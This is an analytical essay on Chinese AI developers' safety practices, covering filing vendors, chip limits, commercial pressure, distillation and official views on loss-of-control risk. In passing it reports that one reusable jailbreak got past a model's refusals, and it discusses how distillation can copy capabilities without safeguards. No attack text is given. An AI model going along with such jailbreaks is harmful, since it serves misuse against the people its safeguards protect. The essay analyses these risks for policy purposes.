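Safety research is growing well, but a university paper on deception does not show that anyone checked Kimi K3 for deception before Moonshot published the weights. The number of people testing models inside each company would better measure readiness, but few companies disclose it. ByteDance's research unit, Seed, is recruiting ten researchers for a new team on alignment and preparedness, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to what its model builders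 get.

Company funding for safety work could soon matter more than philanthropy. Z.ai's co-founder told staff the company would spend the equivalent of $1.5 billion on interpretability, more than twice the highest estimate of annual Western philanthropic funding for AI safety. But he gave no public timetable, and a company can cancel such a plan more easily than a foundation can withdraw a signed grant.

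### Firms that sell safety services

Filing rules have created a market for help with the paperwork. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors on the shopping site Taobao who prepare a company's filing documents for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to write everything in 15 working days and refund the fee if regulators refused the filing. Some local governments pay subsidies far larger than these fees to companies that file successfully, so hiring a vendor can be a good investment even for a small firm.

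Other firms do more than paperwork. RealAI sells adversarial testing and monitoring after launch, and publishes safety research. BotSmart offers tests of "ideological alignment". Zhipu (Z.ai) has said that it uses NetEase, the technology company that also advises on filing, to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment. This is some evidence of private testing beyond what the filing rules require, though Zhipu's statement alone does not show how thorough the tests were.

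BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market was worth 89 billion yuan in 2024 and will reach 242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk doubts these figures. The totals imply annual growth of about 28%, but BotSmart gives 22.3%. Even an accurate total would be little help in assessing frontier risks, because content rules create most of the demand. Demand for harder tests could grow if regulators made companies liable for what their AI agents do.

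### Do developers treat safety as compliance?

Alvin Wang Graylin met Chinese developers at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and reported for the Asia Society that they generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. If he is right, companies probably test little beyond what the filing system requires. The public record mostly fits that prediction, since it contains plenty of work on forbidden content but few results on biology or hacking.

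However, several companies have recently done more than the rules require. DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, and ByteDance is hiring its new team. After visiting about ten companies in spring 2026, Colville reported in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that engineers had been trying to control their agents for months before the CAC issued its agent policy. One team had built its own safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, a US research institute that tests AI agents.

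Disclosure may be improving as well. Concordia AI's 2025 review found that three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published specific safety results. In the year to May 2026, five of ten had done so, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. But the samples differ, and a company could be counted for publishing results from a single test.

Labenz suggests a more sympathetic version of the compliance explanation. In his view, Chinese companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own red lines might seem to be overstepping. This would help explain why Zhipu never published the framework it promised in Seoul. It also implies that companies would start testing for weapons misuse fairly quickly if the CAC told them to.

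A compliance culture can't fully explain why Chinese companies do little safety work, because companies elsewhere also do little. Labenz argues that most of the reported safety gap between China and the United States would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, but the AI Safety Index also supports his argument, since it ranked xAI and the French developer Mistral below Z.ai and Alibaba.

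### Does a shortage of chips leave less for testing?

Several people Graylin met said that US chip controls make Chinese models less safe. They argued that developers with too few chips use them for training and test less thoroughly. Engineers also lose time adapting models to Huawei's chips, which Graylin's contacts described as about two generations behind the best.

The main problem with this argument is that testing costs little compared with training. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a large US developer could copy the work of two leading testing organisations for about $25 million a year. That is at most a thousandth of its estimate for training GPT-6, which is at least $25 billion. The same tests would be a larger share of a smaller company's costs. For a hypothetical Chinese developer that spent $500 million on training,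 they would add 5%, which is noticeable but affordable.

Little of that money would go on computing. At Z.ai's listed prices, ten full attempts at the British institute's simulated network attack would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek already runs millions of sandboxes a day, so it could set aside a few thousand for safety tests with little disruption. Skilled staff are probably scarcer than chips for this purpose. People at US developers told Astral Codex Ten that most of the cost of testing would come from complexity and personnel.

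Colville's visits also count against the argument. He found the same habit of putting off safety work at every company, including those with plenty of computing power.

Chinese companies and officials have an interest in linking chips to safety. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), when the US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in 2024, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Even so, chip shortages may well limit safety work that needs a lot of computing power, such as retraining a large model several times to compare safeguards. But they also slow new models, as Z.ai's delayed releases show, so their overall effect on whether safety keeps pace with deployment is unclear.

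Companies whose chip supply changes would provide stronger evidence. If a developer gained many more chips and began testing every flagship model before release, the shortage would look like a real cause of earlier gaps in testing, but not if the developer only trained larger models.

### Prices, investors and the pressure to release

Chinese users pay little for text chatbots. Graylin reports that the country's developers earn meaningful money at home mainly from video generation, and that their growth now comes from foreign customers. The number of competing models has also fallen sharply from the more than 100 shown at the 2025 conference. Several firms have listed shares in Shanghai or Hong Kong or are preparing to, and Shanghai's STAR Market accepts companies that are not yet profitable.

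A company in this position needs a strong new model to attract customers and investors. If it delays a launch for three weeks of testing, a rival may overshadow it. Most developers feared this when they rushed to release their models before Chinese New Year. Low prices also leave less money for monitoring hosted services. Colville heard that competition was pushing companies to release agents as fast as possible.

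Commercial pressure does not easily explain why DeepSeek publishes safety results inconsistently. According to Graylin, the company is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. US developers face competitors and investors too, and Anthropic and OpenAI also plan to go public.

A company can even benefit from a reputation for safety when it lists its shares. Zhipu, for example, advertised its Seoul commitments in its prospectus. The effect of listing on safety work remains mostly a guess. Comparing how long each company tested its models before and after listing would help settle this, but companies rarely publish their testing dates.

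### Can distillation copy abilities without safeguards?

In distillation, a developer might give a stronger model thousands of programming problems and train its own model on the answers. The new model learns to program, but if none of the problems was harmful, the answers will include no refusals for it to imitate. It also learns nothing from the filters and account monitoring around the stronger model, because these don't show up in ordinary answers.

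Distillation could pass on some safeguards if the developer trained its model on the stronger model's refusals of harmful requests. But a developer that wants a more capable model has little reason to collect refusals, and may discard any it gets by accident.

The evidence that this has happened is indirect. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost all direct harmful requests, but a single reusable jailbreak got past its refusals. A model that had learned only a superficial imitation of another model's refusals might behave this way, but so might one whose developer had done only a little safety training. After distillation, developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests.

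A fair test would start with two copies of the same base model. Researchers would train one on a stronger model's answers and the other on human-written data until both were equally capable, then attack them with the same jailbreaks. If the distilled copy resisted the attacks as well as the other, distillation would not be the cause of the vulnerability to jailbreaks.

The political dispute over distillation is about who may copy a model's abilities, and it would be the same if the safeguards were copied too. China now argues that banning distillation is an unfair trade practice and a bid for technological dominance, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

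### Do Chinese leaders take frontier risk seriously?

Xi's speech of 17 July 2026, which Xinhua published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, is the best evidence that they do. Near the end, he called for constantly refining measures against "loss of control". Sheehan (2026) points out in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that the Chinese wording is stronger than the official English. The literal meaning is that the faster AI advances, the more promptly these measures must improve, which is close to the growth standard for keeping pace.

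However, Sheehan notes that Chinese officials also use the phrase for industrial systems that go wrong. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called Xi's use of it his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but she found it unclear whether he shares the concerns of international safety researchers.

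Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under the Beijing city government, wrote on 30 September that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until it is guaranteed to be controllable. His article appeared in *Study Times*, a Central Party School newspaper for Party officials. Colville reports that Zeng compared the possible catastrophe to Chernobyl and wanted humans to stay involved whenever AI improves itself. His advice conflicts with the plans of Z.ai, whose co-founder Tang Jie has named superintelligence and self-improving AI as goals. Publication in a Party newspaper does not show that China's leaders agree with Zeng.

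Some officials and experts sound less worried. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in 2025, and in November of that year Alibaba's chief executive said AI would not surpass humans for "a very long time", according to Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*. Leaders who think a risk is decades away may still take it seriously.

Beijing's reaction to American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 is weak evidence of how seriously it takes AI risk. CNA reports that the state-run China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and that Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry warned against "fearmongering". But the proposal was also meant to keep China behind. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".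 A Chinese official could accept all of Amodei's warnings about the danger and still refuse such a plan. The Trump administration also rejected the slowdown.

Amodei also wanted independent evaluators inside each company, with continuing access during model training. China has not adopted this either. Its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules do not provide for permanent outside evaluators within companies, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

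Two other statements help distinguish views of the proposal from views of the risk. In January, Zeng told the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that countries should slow the race to superintelligence, so the idea is not taboo when it comes from a Chinese scientist. In the same week that state media attacked the American calls, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced US models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, so he evidently takes dangerous capabilities seriously, at least in other countries' models.

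Sceptics think Beijing's interest is mostly tactical. Before the September summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. A former US official quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled that China was unreceptive to the subject at first, then saw little downside in talking. But Chinese officials have also raised frontier risks at home, in documents that few foreigners read, which is hard to explain as diplomacy alone.

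The most convincing account comes from Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, who told DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant, low priority while Chinese models lagged, and gave it more attention as the models approached the frontier. If she is right, the concern is genuine but recent, which would explain why speeches and frameworks have come faster than binding rules.

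### How much time does following buy?

A developer that trails the leaders can copy safety methods from their system cards and use free tools such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. Chinese developers do borrow in this way. One team, for example, drew on METR's work. The lag also gives software makers time to fix flaws found by the leading US models before a Chinese model can find them.

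Lu's account suggests that officials partly wasted this advantage by treating the lag as a reason to wait. The advantage also shrinks whenever a Chinese model catches up, and some dispute that Chinese companies will stay behind. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he believes in superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a plan only to follow others.

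Copying safety methods also takes work on each new model. A developer can reuse another company's list of biology questions in a day, but it has to run them, judge the answers and train its own model to resist misuse. Some of the leading developers' most useful safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, cannot protect downloaded copies.

Chinese officials may underrate this problem because they have so much control at home. Labenz found them fairly relaxed about open weights, partly because they believe they could make cloud companies remove a dangerous model and track down anyone still running it. He thinks they may be right about China. But no other government has that much control over its internet, so a model Beijing withdrew at home would still be available everywhere else, including to someone using it to make a pathogen that could spread back to China.
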